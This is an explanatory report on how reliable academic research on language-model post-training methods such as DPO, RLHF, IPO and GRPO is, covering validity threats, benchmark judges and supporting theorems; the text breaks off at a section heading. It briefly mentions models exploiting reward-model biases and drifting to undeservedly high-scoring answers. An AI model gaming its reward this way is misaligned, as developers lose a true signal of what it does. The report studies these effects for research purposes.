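# Can University Researchers Still Produce Trustworthy Findings About Post-Training Methods?

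## What post-training is and what a trustworthy finding requires

Post-training is all the training a language model receives after pretraining on general text. Pretraining produces a base model, which predicts the next word of a document, so it continues a text instead of replying to it. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, or a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering. The main methods are fine-tuning on example answers, learning from preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning.

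Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, use these tools on very large models and rarely publish the whole procedure. University groups publish many new post-training methods, but they usually test them on models with fewer than ten billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and often use a company's model to judge which answers are better. Readers need to understand some of the mechanics to assess these results, because a single coefficient in a formula can matter more than the choice of method.

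### From a base model to an assistant

*An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) uses the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old" to show what a preference is. Nathan Lambert has trained open models at the company Hugging Face and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). His prompt can also illustrate the other post-training methods. A base model may continue it with more prompts of the same kind, since a list of classroom exercises is a likely piece of text. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), gives a similar example, in which a base model continues "What is the capital of France?" with questions about Germany and Italy.

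Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first remedy. Developers collect prompts together with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers, by lowering the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta\left(y^\star_t \mid x,\, y^\star_{<t}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^\star_t$ is the $t$-th token (a word or piece of a word) of the example answer, $y^\star_{<t}$ are the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to each token of the example. After SFT, the model replies to the moon-landing prompt with an explanation. But SFT needs someone to supply the ideal answer, and its data includes no examples of what to avoid.

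Comparing two answers is often easier than writing a perfect one. Lambert's lecture gives an example with two accurate answers. One is encyclopedic and covers the Apollo program and the collection of samples. The other describes in plain words a special rocket and two astronauts who walked around and came home. Only the plain answer suits a six-year-old. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as better. The usual notation is $y_w$ for the winning answer and $y_l$ for the losing one.

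A reward model learns from many such pairs to give any answer a score $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's own parameters. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, links scores to choices:

$$\Pr\left[\,y_w \text{ beats } y_l\,\right] = \sigma(d), \qquad d = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a labeler prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ as an answer to $x$. It depends only on $d$, the difference in scores. If the plain answer scores 2 points higher, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers it is 88%.

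Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to earn high scores. The objective has two parts, a reward and a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right]$$

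$\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts, and $y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ means that the model being trained generates the answer. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and answers. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the trained model's answers, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers. The positive number $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes divergence. The penalty matters because a reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data, and without the penalty, training can lead the model to odd answers with undeserved high scores.

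Early RLHF maximized this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. PPO then raises the probability of tokens in answers that scored above expectation and lowers the probability of tokens in the rest, but it limits how far one update can go. Another network, the value model, provides the expected score. According to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the value model is typically about as large as the model in training. A PPO run therefore involves four networks (the model in training and the value, reward and reference models), which is a lot for a small laboratory.

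Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs two. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from the exact solution of the RLHF objective a loss that uses preference pairs directly, with no separate reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pairs}}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho_\theta(y_w) - \log\rho_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_\theta(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

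$\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pairs}}$ is the set of preference pairs, and the other symbols keep their meaning. The ratio $\rho_\theta(y)$ measures how much more likely an answer $y$ has become since training began. At the first step both ratios equal 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of the plain moon-landing answer and halves that of the encyclopedic one. The loss falls only to 0.626 with $\beta=0.1$, but to 0.405 with $\beta=0.5$. So $\beta$ controls how soon a pair stops influencing training, and its value strongly affects results.

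Rafailov and colleagues worked at Stanford and the research institute CZ Biohub and used models of up to six billion parameters. Many DPO variants followed, each with a different loss. IPO replaces the logistic function with a squared error, KTO learns from unpaired answers, and ORPO and SimPO drop the reference model. SimPO scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and trains the model to score the preferred answer above the rejected one by a set margin.

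Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, goes back to reinforcement learning but drops the value model. For each question the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and each answer's score is compared with the group's:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantage $\hat{A}_i$ determines how strongly to raise or lower the probability of answer $i$, $r_i$ is that answer's reward, and std is the standard deviation. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question and scored them with a reward model. Later studies commonly use a verifiable reward instead. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines this reward as 1 if the answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise.

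There is no answer key for explaining something to a six-year-old, so the moon-landing prompt has to become a question like "In what year did people first land on the moon?" If two of eight answers say 1969, the mean reward is 0.25, and each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

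### The typical academic study

Most university papers on preference optimization follow a pattern that Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), at the University of Virginia and Princeton, set out in *SimPO*. They fine-tuned two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on UltraChat-200k, a public set of conversations. Then they trained each model separately with each method being compared, using preference pairs from UltraFeedback. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) describes the common form of UltraFeedback as about 64,000 prompts with four answers each, scored by GPT-4. The highest-scoring answer becomes the winner, and a random pick from the other three becomes the loser.

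Meng and colleagues evaluated models on three sets of open-ended requests: AlpacaEval 2 (805 requests), Arena-Hard (500) and MT-Bench (80). On AlpacaEval 2, an LLM judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each answer with one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. The main metric is the length-controlled win rate, the share of comparisons the model wins, corrected for answer length. For Mistral-7B, this rate was 8.4% after SFT alone, 15.1% after DPO and 21.5% after SimPO. In a second setup, they started from instruction-tuned models released by Meta and Mistral, whose training data are not public, and used those models to generate new answers for the preference pairs.

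Meng and colleagues urged others to adopt their settings, and two years later people still do. In *LSC-DPO*, an October 2026 paper from Northeastern University, Qu, Han and colleagues propose a rule that adjusts $\beta$ during training. They kept Llama-3-8B and added the newer Qwen3-8B. On Llama-3-8B, they report a length-controlled win rate of 22.7%, against 19.2% for DPO. Each run of their method took less than two hours on four H200 processors. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports using four older A100 processors for its Mistral-7B runs. Departures from Meng and colleagues' settings tend to be small. For instance, *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) adds an open judge, Llama-3.3 70B, alongside GPT-4.

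A shared set-up saves work and makes papers easier to compare, but their results can still differ widely. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also follows Meng and colleagues' settings on Llama-3-8B, but uses GPT-4.1 as judge. It reports a length-controlled win rate of 9.4% for DPO, half of what Qu and colleagues found. The two teams evaluated different trained DPO models, so the judge may not account for all of the difference. Still, a reader who compared a number from one paper's table with those in the other's would be badly misled.

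The term "university researchers" most clearly covers people who do the work from a university post or as students, but its boundary is blurred. Mixed teams are common. Pang and colleagues, for example, come from the University of California, Santa Cruz, Northeastern, Rutgers and a company, Docta.ai. Ai2 is a nonprofit institute that publishes its data and code, as a good university group would, but trains models well beyond most universities' means. Companies also run small studies. DeepSeek, for example, tested GRPO on a model of seven billion parameters. In all these cases, the size of the experiment limits the evidence more than the employer does. This report therefore uses "academic scale" as a separate label for experiments on models of up to about ten billion parameters with a few processors, whoever runs them.

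### How the recipes of large developers changed

The academic pattern is to test one stage of training in isolation. That stage was a large part of the whole procedure in 2022 but no longer is. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change through recipes published up to June 2026, and the table draws on its outlines. In the table, "rejection sampling" means generating many answers, keeping those a reward model or checker rates best, and fine-tuning on them.

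| Date | Model | Stages after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | InstructGPT (OpenAI) | SFT, reward model, PPO |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 (Meta) | SFT, then repeated rounds of rejection sampling and PPO, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety |
| July 2024 | Llama 3 (Meta) | Six rounds, each with a reward model, rejection sampling, SFT and DPO |
| November 2024 | Tülu 3 (Ai2) | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
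| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | SFT, reinforcement learning on reasoning, rejection sampling with SFT, final reinforcement learning |
| January 2026 | MiMo Flash V2 (Xiaomi) | SFT, about six specialist models, distillation into one model |
| June 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | SFT, then two rounds of distillation from more than ten specialists |

Lambert recalls that for some months after the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, no influential model used the method, until teams found that it needed a lower learning rate. In 2024 it dominated open recipes. Datasets grew too, from roughly 10,000 instruction examples for InstructGPT to about a million for Tülu 3, which also used about a million preference pairs.

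The newest stage in the table is multi-teacher on-policy distillation. A developer first trains several specialists, for example in mathematics, code and tool use, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning. A general student model then writes its own answers to prompts from every domain, and training moves its probabilities for each token toward those of the relevant specialist. Lambert and Timbers say developers do this because mixing mathematics, code and agent tasks in a single reinforcement learning run eventually improves one ability at the expense of another, and because separate specialists let separate teams work in parallel.

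Not every laboratory works this way. The Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with SFT, then with joint reinforcement learning on text and images, and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 stays closer to the DeepSeek R1 pattern. Moonshot's later Kimi K3, however, was distilled from nine specialists, according to Lambert's textbook.

DPO is not a separate stage in the outlines of MiMo Flash V2 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, though individual specialists may still go through something like it. A developer who reads a paper on a new DPO loss therefore has to ask whether the gain would remain after reinforcement learning on ten domains and a final distillation. An experiment with SFT and one preference stage is not designed to answer that. Such experiments can also use far less computing. A run of Qu and colleagues' method takes fewer than eight processor-hours, whereas Lambert puts single experimental runs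 in current research on scaling reinforcement learning at 10,000 to 100,000.

### Four ways a finding can fail

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, offer a vocabulary for this gap. They work at the universities of Tübingen and Vienna, and most of their examples concern pretraining, but the scheme carries over to post-training with little change. They treat a question about training as a question about cause and effect, and define the recipe-specific treatment effect as

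$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}\left[y(a)\mid\psi\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[y(\varnothing)\mid\psi\right]$$

The recipe $\psi$ is everything a developer controls in training, such as the architecture, the data and the optimizer. The treatment $a$ is a change to that recipe, and $\varnothing$ means no change. The outcome $y$ is what one measures after training, written $y(a)$ with the change and $y(\varnothing)$ without it, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the remaining randomness. For example, $\psi$ could be Meng and colleagues' Mistral-7B recipe with DPO, $a$ the swap from DPO to SimPO, and $y$ the length-controlled win rate. Their estimate of $\tau$ is then $21.5 - 15.1 = 6.4$ percentage points.

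Because the formula includes $\psi$, the claim "SimPO beats DPO by 6.4 points" is incomplete unless it names the recipe. König and colleagues then borrow four types of validity from the social sciences, and each type can fail while the others hold.

**Statistical validity** means that the estimate is reliable given a limited and noisy sample. *PLC-DPO* (2026), a paper on noisy preference pairs, scores only the first 200 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts to reduce the cost of commercial judges. By ordinary sampling theory, a win rate of 20% has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points on 200 prompts, compared with about 2.8 on all 805. Qu and colleagues' method leads SimPO by 3.0 points on Llama-3-8B, a gap that sampling error on 200 prompts could easily obscure. A paired analysis would help, since both methods answer the same prompts. But neither these margins nor a paired analysis would account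 for variation between training runs with different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, and Qu and colleagues' main results table gives only one figure per method.

A finding has **internal validity** if the change being tested caused the measured difference. König and colleagues consider this the strength of small controlled experiments, because the researcher can hold everything else fixed. In post-training, that has to include the effort spent on tuning. Qu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with ordinary DPO at five values of $\beta$ and changed nothing else. The win rate fell from 19.2% at $\beta=0.01$ to 8.7% at 0.1 and 6.6% at 0.8, slightly below the 6.8% of the model before any preference training. That 12.6-point range is larger than almost any gain that papers claim for a new loss. A comparison against DPO at $\beta=0.1$ would make nearly every rival look like a large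 improvement. Qu and colleagues compared their method against DPO at its best tested value, and their 3.5-point lead is more believable for that reason.

A study has **construct validity** if its treatment and outcome are the ones the research question is about. König and colleagues leave aside whether a benchmark measures what it is named for, because that problem arises at any scale. Under their formal condition, a substitute outcome $y'$ is valid if $\tau(a,y;\psi)=\tau(a,y';\psi)$. For example, a verdict from GPT-4 is a substitute outcome if the question is whether people would prefer a model's answers.

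OpenAI had retired the judge behind earlier Arena-Hard results, so Qu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to score the Llama-3-8B models that Meng and colleagues had released. The SFT model got 26.4%, SimPO 20.1% and DPO 16.3%. All eight preference-trained models did worse than the SFT model, which had no preference training. Under the original judge, Meng and colleagues' Mistral-7B had improved from 1.3% after SFT to 16.6% after SimPO. The new scores show that "better" in these papers can mean "better according to one version of GPT-4", but they don't show which judge is closer to human opinion.

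**External validity** means that the effect holds for the recipe of interest. For a small recipe $\psi'$ and a target recipe $\psi$, the condition is $\tau(a,y;\psi)=\tau(a,y;\psi')$. A difference in size is only one reason it can fail. On Qu and colleagues' Llama-3-8B, switching from DPO to SimPO raises the score by 0.5 points instead of 6.4, and on their Qwen3-8B it lowers the score by 0.4. These models are nearly the same size and use the same preference data and benchmark. Tuning may explain part of the spread, but an effect that disappears between similar 8B models gives weak grounds for predicting the effect on a model a hundred times larger.

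König and colleagues state categorically that experiments on small models alone cannot show that a result extends to large ones. That requires additional experiments at the larger size. A trend across several small models is not enough, because extending it to larger models assumes what needs to be shown. They grant that such extrapolation often works for pretraining loss, where one team predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the computing. Extrapolating benchmark scores has had mixed results, and predictions often fail when the rest of the training recipe changes. Small models cannot be used to study an ability that appears only above a certain size.

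### Three claims that need different evidence

Much of the argument over university findings comes from confusing three claims: that a run can be repeated, that a method is better, and that the method is better at the frontier.

Repeating a run requires the code, the data, the starting model, the settings and the judge. It can become impossible through nobody's fault, as happened with Arena-Hard when the judge was no longer available. A successful repetition shows only that the procedure yields the published number. If the original result depended on a lucky seed or a badly tuned baseline, repeating the run will reproduce the same misleading gap between the two methods.

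The claim that a method is better is a claim about $\tau$, the average difference between the methods over many runs, with both methods' settings chosen equally carefully, on an outcome that matters to users. It can be true even if the original run is lost, and the best support for it is a different team finding the same sign with its own seeds, data and judge. Lambert warns in his textbook that published RLHF results are "often noisy and hard to reproduce across multiple settings", and advises reading several papers on a topic before believing any one of them. University groups can meet this standard at academic scale. At eight processor-hours a run, they can run many seeds and search properly over $\beta$, so the compute required is seldom a full excuse for a paper that lacks them.

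A claim that a method is superior at the frontier is about a different $\psi$, one with far larger models, many more stages and data that outsiders cannot see. Even careful experiments at eight billion parameters can neither confirm nor refute it, since a method that fails on small models might still work on large ones. König and colleagues name a few things that can narrow the gap between small and frontier models: someone with the means can train the large model and check, a field can build up a record of which kinds of result have carried over before, or a theory can give a reason to expect the effect at any size.

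## Mathematical results and their assumptions

Proving a theorem about post-training takes little computing power and does not depend on a commercial judge, and the result applies to a model of any size that meets its assumptions. University groups can therefore compete with companies on equal terms, and most of the theorems below have university authors. The difficulty is in getting from the assumptions to a real training run. DPO is a good example because its derivation is short and correct.

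### How DPO follows from the RLHF objective

Rafailov and colleagues start from the RLHF objective, the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model. Fix one prompt $x$ and let $\pi$ be any assignment of probabilities to answers. The objective for that prompt is

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\right] + \beta\log Z(x)$$

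where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The right-hand side comes from writing $r$ as $\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$ and collecting terms. Only the divergence depends on $\pi$. It is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the single best solution. The optimal model multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

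Suppose the reference model gives the plain and the encyclopedic moon-landing answers a probability of 50% each. If their rewards are 2 and 0 and $\beta=1$, the multipliers are 7.39 and 1, $Z$ is 4.19, and the optimal probabilities are 88% and 12%.

With two answers $Z$ is easy to compute. A real language model can write so many answers that nobody can add them up, so the formula for $\pi^*$ is of little direct use. Rafailov and colleagues turn it around and solve for the reward:

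$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for each and cancels:

$$\Pr\left[\,y_w \text{ beats } y_l\,\right] = \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log\rho^*(y_w) - \log\rho^*(y_l)\big]\Big), \qquad \rho^*(y) = \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

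In the example, the two log-ratios are 0.57 and −1.43. Subtracting them cancels $Z$ and leaves 2, the original gap in reward. The last step is to replace $\pi^*$ with the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ and find the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the pairs.

For the minimum of this loss to be the RLHF optimum, four things have to be true:

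- Every answer has a score, and labelers choose between answers as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.
- The network can represent $\pi^*$ for some setting of its parameters.
- The preference data pin down the scores of all the answers that the trained model might write.
- Training actually reaches the minimum.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that DPO loses no generality. Any reward function can be written as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for some model $\pi$, plus a shift that depends only on the prompt. In the proof, $\pi$ can be any table of probabilities, but a network with a fixed number of parameters cannot represent every such table.

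### Preferences that no score can represent

Bradley-Terry is a stronger assumption than it looks, because it can fail even when no labeler's ranking is circular. Suppose labelers prefer answer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time. Each preference has log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), of about 1. The model gives each answer a score and treats the log-odds of a preference as the difference between two scores, so the log-odds for A over C must be about 2, which is a probability of 88%. If labelers prefer A to C only 73% of the time, no set of scores fits all three preferences.

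Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, call the mismatch around such a triangle its curl. In this example it is 1 (1 + 1 − 1). They prove that the average squared curl is zero exactly when preferences fit Bradley-Terry. Under some extra conditions, they also prove that a positive value sets a lower bound on the DPO loss that increasing the network's capacity cannot remove. Small experiments cannot establish a limit like this, which still holds at frontier scale. The size of the curl in real preference data is a separate, empirical question.

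Going back to a separate reward model doesn't help if that model also uses Bradley-Terry. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO and RLHF share the same optimum even when preferences violate Bradley-Terry, as long as a best-fitting finite reward exists. The paper's criticism of DPO is based on the case where no such reward exists.

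### When the penalty stops working

Suppose every labeler prefers the plain answer. The Bradley-Terry model gives a preference probability of 100% only if the reward gap is infinite. An infinite gap divided by any $\beta$ is still infinite, so the optimal model never writes the encyclopedic answer, however strong the penalty for diverging from the reference model.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, propose IPO as a remedy. It keeps the penalty but rewards an answer for its probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1, where DPO in effect uses the log-odds of winning, which have no upper limit. With the ratio $\rho_\theta$ from the DPO loss, the IPO loss is

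$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pairs}}}\left[\left(\log\rho_\theta(y_w)-\log\rho_\theta(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows, while IPO's loss reaches its minimum at a gap of $1/(2\beta)$ and rises beyond it.

If two answers start at 50% each and a share $p$ of labelers prefer the plain one, the optimal probability of the plain answer is $\sigma\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\tfrac{p}{1-p}\right)$ under DPO and $\sigma\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}(p-\tfrac12)\right)$ under IPO.

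| Labelers who prefer the plain answer | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 53% | 57% | 51% |
| 99% | 99% | 61% | 62% | 51% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 62% | 51% |

With $\beta=10$, DPO's answer jumps from 61% to 100% when the last 1% of labelers change their minds. IPO's hardly moves.

Small samples often produce unanimous preferences. If the true preference for the plain answer is 80%, three labelers will all choose it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). When a dataset has only one label per pair, every preference in it is unanimous. According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, this affects RLHF with a separate reward model less, because a trained reward model never reaches the infinite scores that would fit such data perfectly.

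The experiments in the IPO paper are tiny, and none trained a language model. One trained a table of three probabilities on three comparisons, ten times for each setting, and DPO always ended up giving a single answer a probability of 100%, whatever the value of $\beta$. The paper also mentions that stopping early reduces this problem, and practitioners do stop DPO early. The argument therefore establishes where DPO would end up after unlimited training, but measured comparisons are needed to determine whether IPO produces better language models.

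### Answers missing from the data

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in a pair. Wills and colleagues point out that both answers can lose probability while the ratio improves, and that the lost probability must go to other outputs. In the example, the optimal model gives the two answers 88% and 12%. If both fall by a twentieth, to 84% and 11%, and the remaining 5% goes to a string of nonsense that never appears in the data, the DPO loss is exactly the same.

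Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this weakness into a theorem about coverage, meaning how well the data represent the answers a trained model might write. They assume that the preference pairs come from the reference model. Global coverage then requires a constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\mathrm{glo}}$$

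for every prompt, every answer and every model $\pi$ that training could produce. Local coverage requires the same, with a constant $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$, but only for models within a set divergence of the reference model.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage. Their counterexample has three possible answers, and the reference model never produces the third. A model whose implied DPO rewards are accurate on average for the other two can still put probability on the third, which makes its divergence from the reference model infinite.

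Local coverage is enough for online RLHF. The model writes new answers throughout training, and the penalty applies to those answers, so it discourages nonsense once the model starts to write it. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, the trained model's divergence from the reference model is at most $2R/\beta$. If the rewards have mean squared error $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's answers, DPO falls short of the best achievable objective by at most order $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and RLHF by at most order $C_{\mathrm{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $C_{\mathrm{loc}} \le C_{\mathrm{glo}}$.

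DPO and RLHF both need preference pairs. DPO needs them to cover everything the model could end up writing, while RLHF needs coverage only near the reference model. RLHF also needs a steady supply of the model's own answers, scored by the reward model, but no new human labels.

A real language model gives every string some probability, so global coverage always holds formally. But a 100-token answer with a probability of one in ten for each token has a probability of $10^{-100}$, which makes the constant about $10^{100}$ and the numerical guarantee useless. The effect behind the theorem still occurs, though. If the nonsense string has a probability of $10^{-100}$ under the reference model, moving 5% of the probability to it raises the divergence from 0.33 to about 11.6.

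Song and colleagues checked for this drift with HyPO, which adds to DPO a divergence penalty on the model's own unlabeled answers. They trained models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarize, with three seeds each. Compared with DPO, HyPO reduced divergence from 44.9 to 27.1 for the smaller model and from 69.0 to 49.0 for the larger, far more than the variation between seeds. It also raised the win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, by 4.3 and 6.1 points. The smaller model's win rate had a standard deviation between seeds of about 2.5 points under each method, so the evidence that HyPO reduces drift is stronger than the evidence that it improves summaries.

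Two later papers qualify the result. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, doubt that DPO training would reach the model in Song and colleagues' counterexample. They also show that perfect coverage is not enough. Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, each starting at a probability of one third. The model has a single parameter, and raising the first answer's probability lowers the second's. When nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third, and $\beta=10$, DPO fits them by moving the probabilities to 36.7%, 30.1% and 33.2%. The best answer becomes less likely and the average reward drops from 2.00 to 1.97, even with unlimited clean data and exact optimization.

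This is consistent with Song and colleagues' proof that global coverage suffices if DPO's implied rewards are accurate, because a network that is too rigid cannot meet that condition. A larger network may come closer, so this failure, unlike the curl, could matter less for frontier models than for the smaller models academics study. We cannot infer from a one-parameter example how rigid an 8B model still is.

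*CroCo* (2026), a paper on preference tuning across languages, reports that online DPO did worse than offline DPO when a separate reward model supplied the labels. It attributes this to a feedback loop in which the model learns to exploit the reward model's biases when scoring the model's changing answers. By contrast, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) argues that, for simplified (linear softmax) models, on-policy DPO converges much faster than offline training because each round produces more informative data for the next. Both results can hold, since the theory compares how fast each method learns from sound preferences, while the feedback loop arises from labels that get worse as the model changes.

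### A theorem tested in training runs

Developers usually rate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that an accurate reward model can still train a language model slowly, because training speed depends on reward variance, which is how widely the scores spread over the answers the language model is likely to write.

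Two reward models could both prefer the plain answer to the encyclopedic one, and either of those to nonsense that the language model almost never writes. One might score them 1, 0 and −1, and the other 0.51, 0.49 and −1. If the first two answers each have a probability of about half, the reward variance is 0.25 for the first reward model and 0.0001 for the second. With the second, nearly every answer gets almost the same score, so training has little difference in reward to learn from. The extreme case is GRPO when all eight answers are right, which makes every advantage zero.

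Their main theorem states that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

$$\left(\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]\right]\right)^{-1/3}$$

In the example, that lower bound is about 14 times higher for the second reward model, other things being equal. The proof covers models that generate text one token at a time, as real ones do, but assumes exact gradients and infinitely small training steps. Another theorem shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one. That theorem also assumes a separate adjustable parameter for every possible answer.

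The Princeton group then tested the prediction on Pythia-2.8B, an open model. They used a public reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human preferences to define the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the language model's own answers and UltraFeedback's. They made a sixth by squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing the ranking, which kept it perfectly accurate but gave it low variance. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, they trained the language model three times with each, using RLOO, a method related to GRPO.

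The squeezed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than the less accurate reward models. Its variance was 0.11, while the other five had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 and ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the model's own answers correctly. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), training on one of these five even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and overall accuracy.

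Those correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of them built to show the effect, and Razin and colleagues warn that the correlation for accuracy depends on which models are included. The squeezed reward is better evidence because it differs from the true reward only in the spacing of its scores. The researchers found similar results with a 1B model and with another stand-in for human preferences. Accuracy still matters in longer runs, where the true reward leveled off sooner under the learned reward models and could fall. In a second experiment, training with the highest-variance public reward model raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise accordingly.

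The theorem shows that low reward variance makes training slow, but it does not follow that any added variance makes training fast. *ReDit* (2025) restates the theorem, concludes that raising variance can speed up training, and raises it by adding random noise to the rewards. Noise spreads the scores without separating good answers from bad, so if the method works, there must be another explanation.

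A Princeton follow-up, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), shows that the theory is far from a usable rule. It proves that training can stall for arbitrarily long on a mediocre answer the model already writes often, so a reward model that wrongly scores that answer low can help. The paper also introduces accuracy measures that weight errors by the harm they do. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these measures usually predicted results after RLHF better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

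### What a proof leaves open

The DPO derivation, the IPO argument and Gopalan and colleagues' example all describe the minimum of a loss. A real run stops before reaching it, at a point that depends on the learning rate, the number of epochs and the order of the data. The DPO derivation includes none of these, yet DPO became widely used only after teams lowered the learning rate.

Limited data add another error, which Wills and colleagues bound separately from the errors due to curl and limited capacity. An upper bound can be far above the actual error in a particular dataset. A result stated only as "of order" some quantity omits constants that may depend on the network, so it can give the direction of an effect without its size in win-rate points.

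The derivation of DPO also holds for every positive $\beta$, so no one could have predicted from it how strongly Qu and colleagues' win rates depended on the choice of $\beta$.

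## Controlled comparisons of preference-optimization methods

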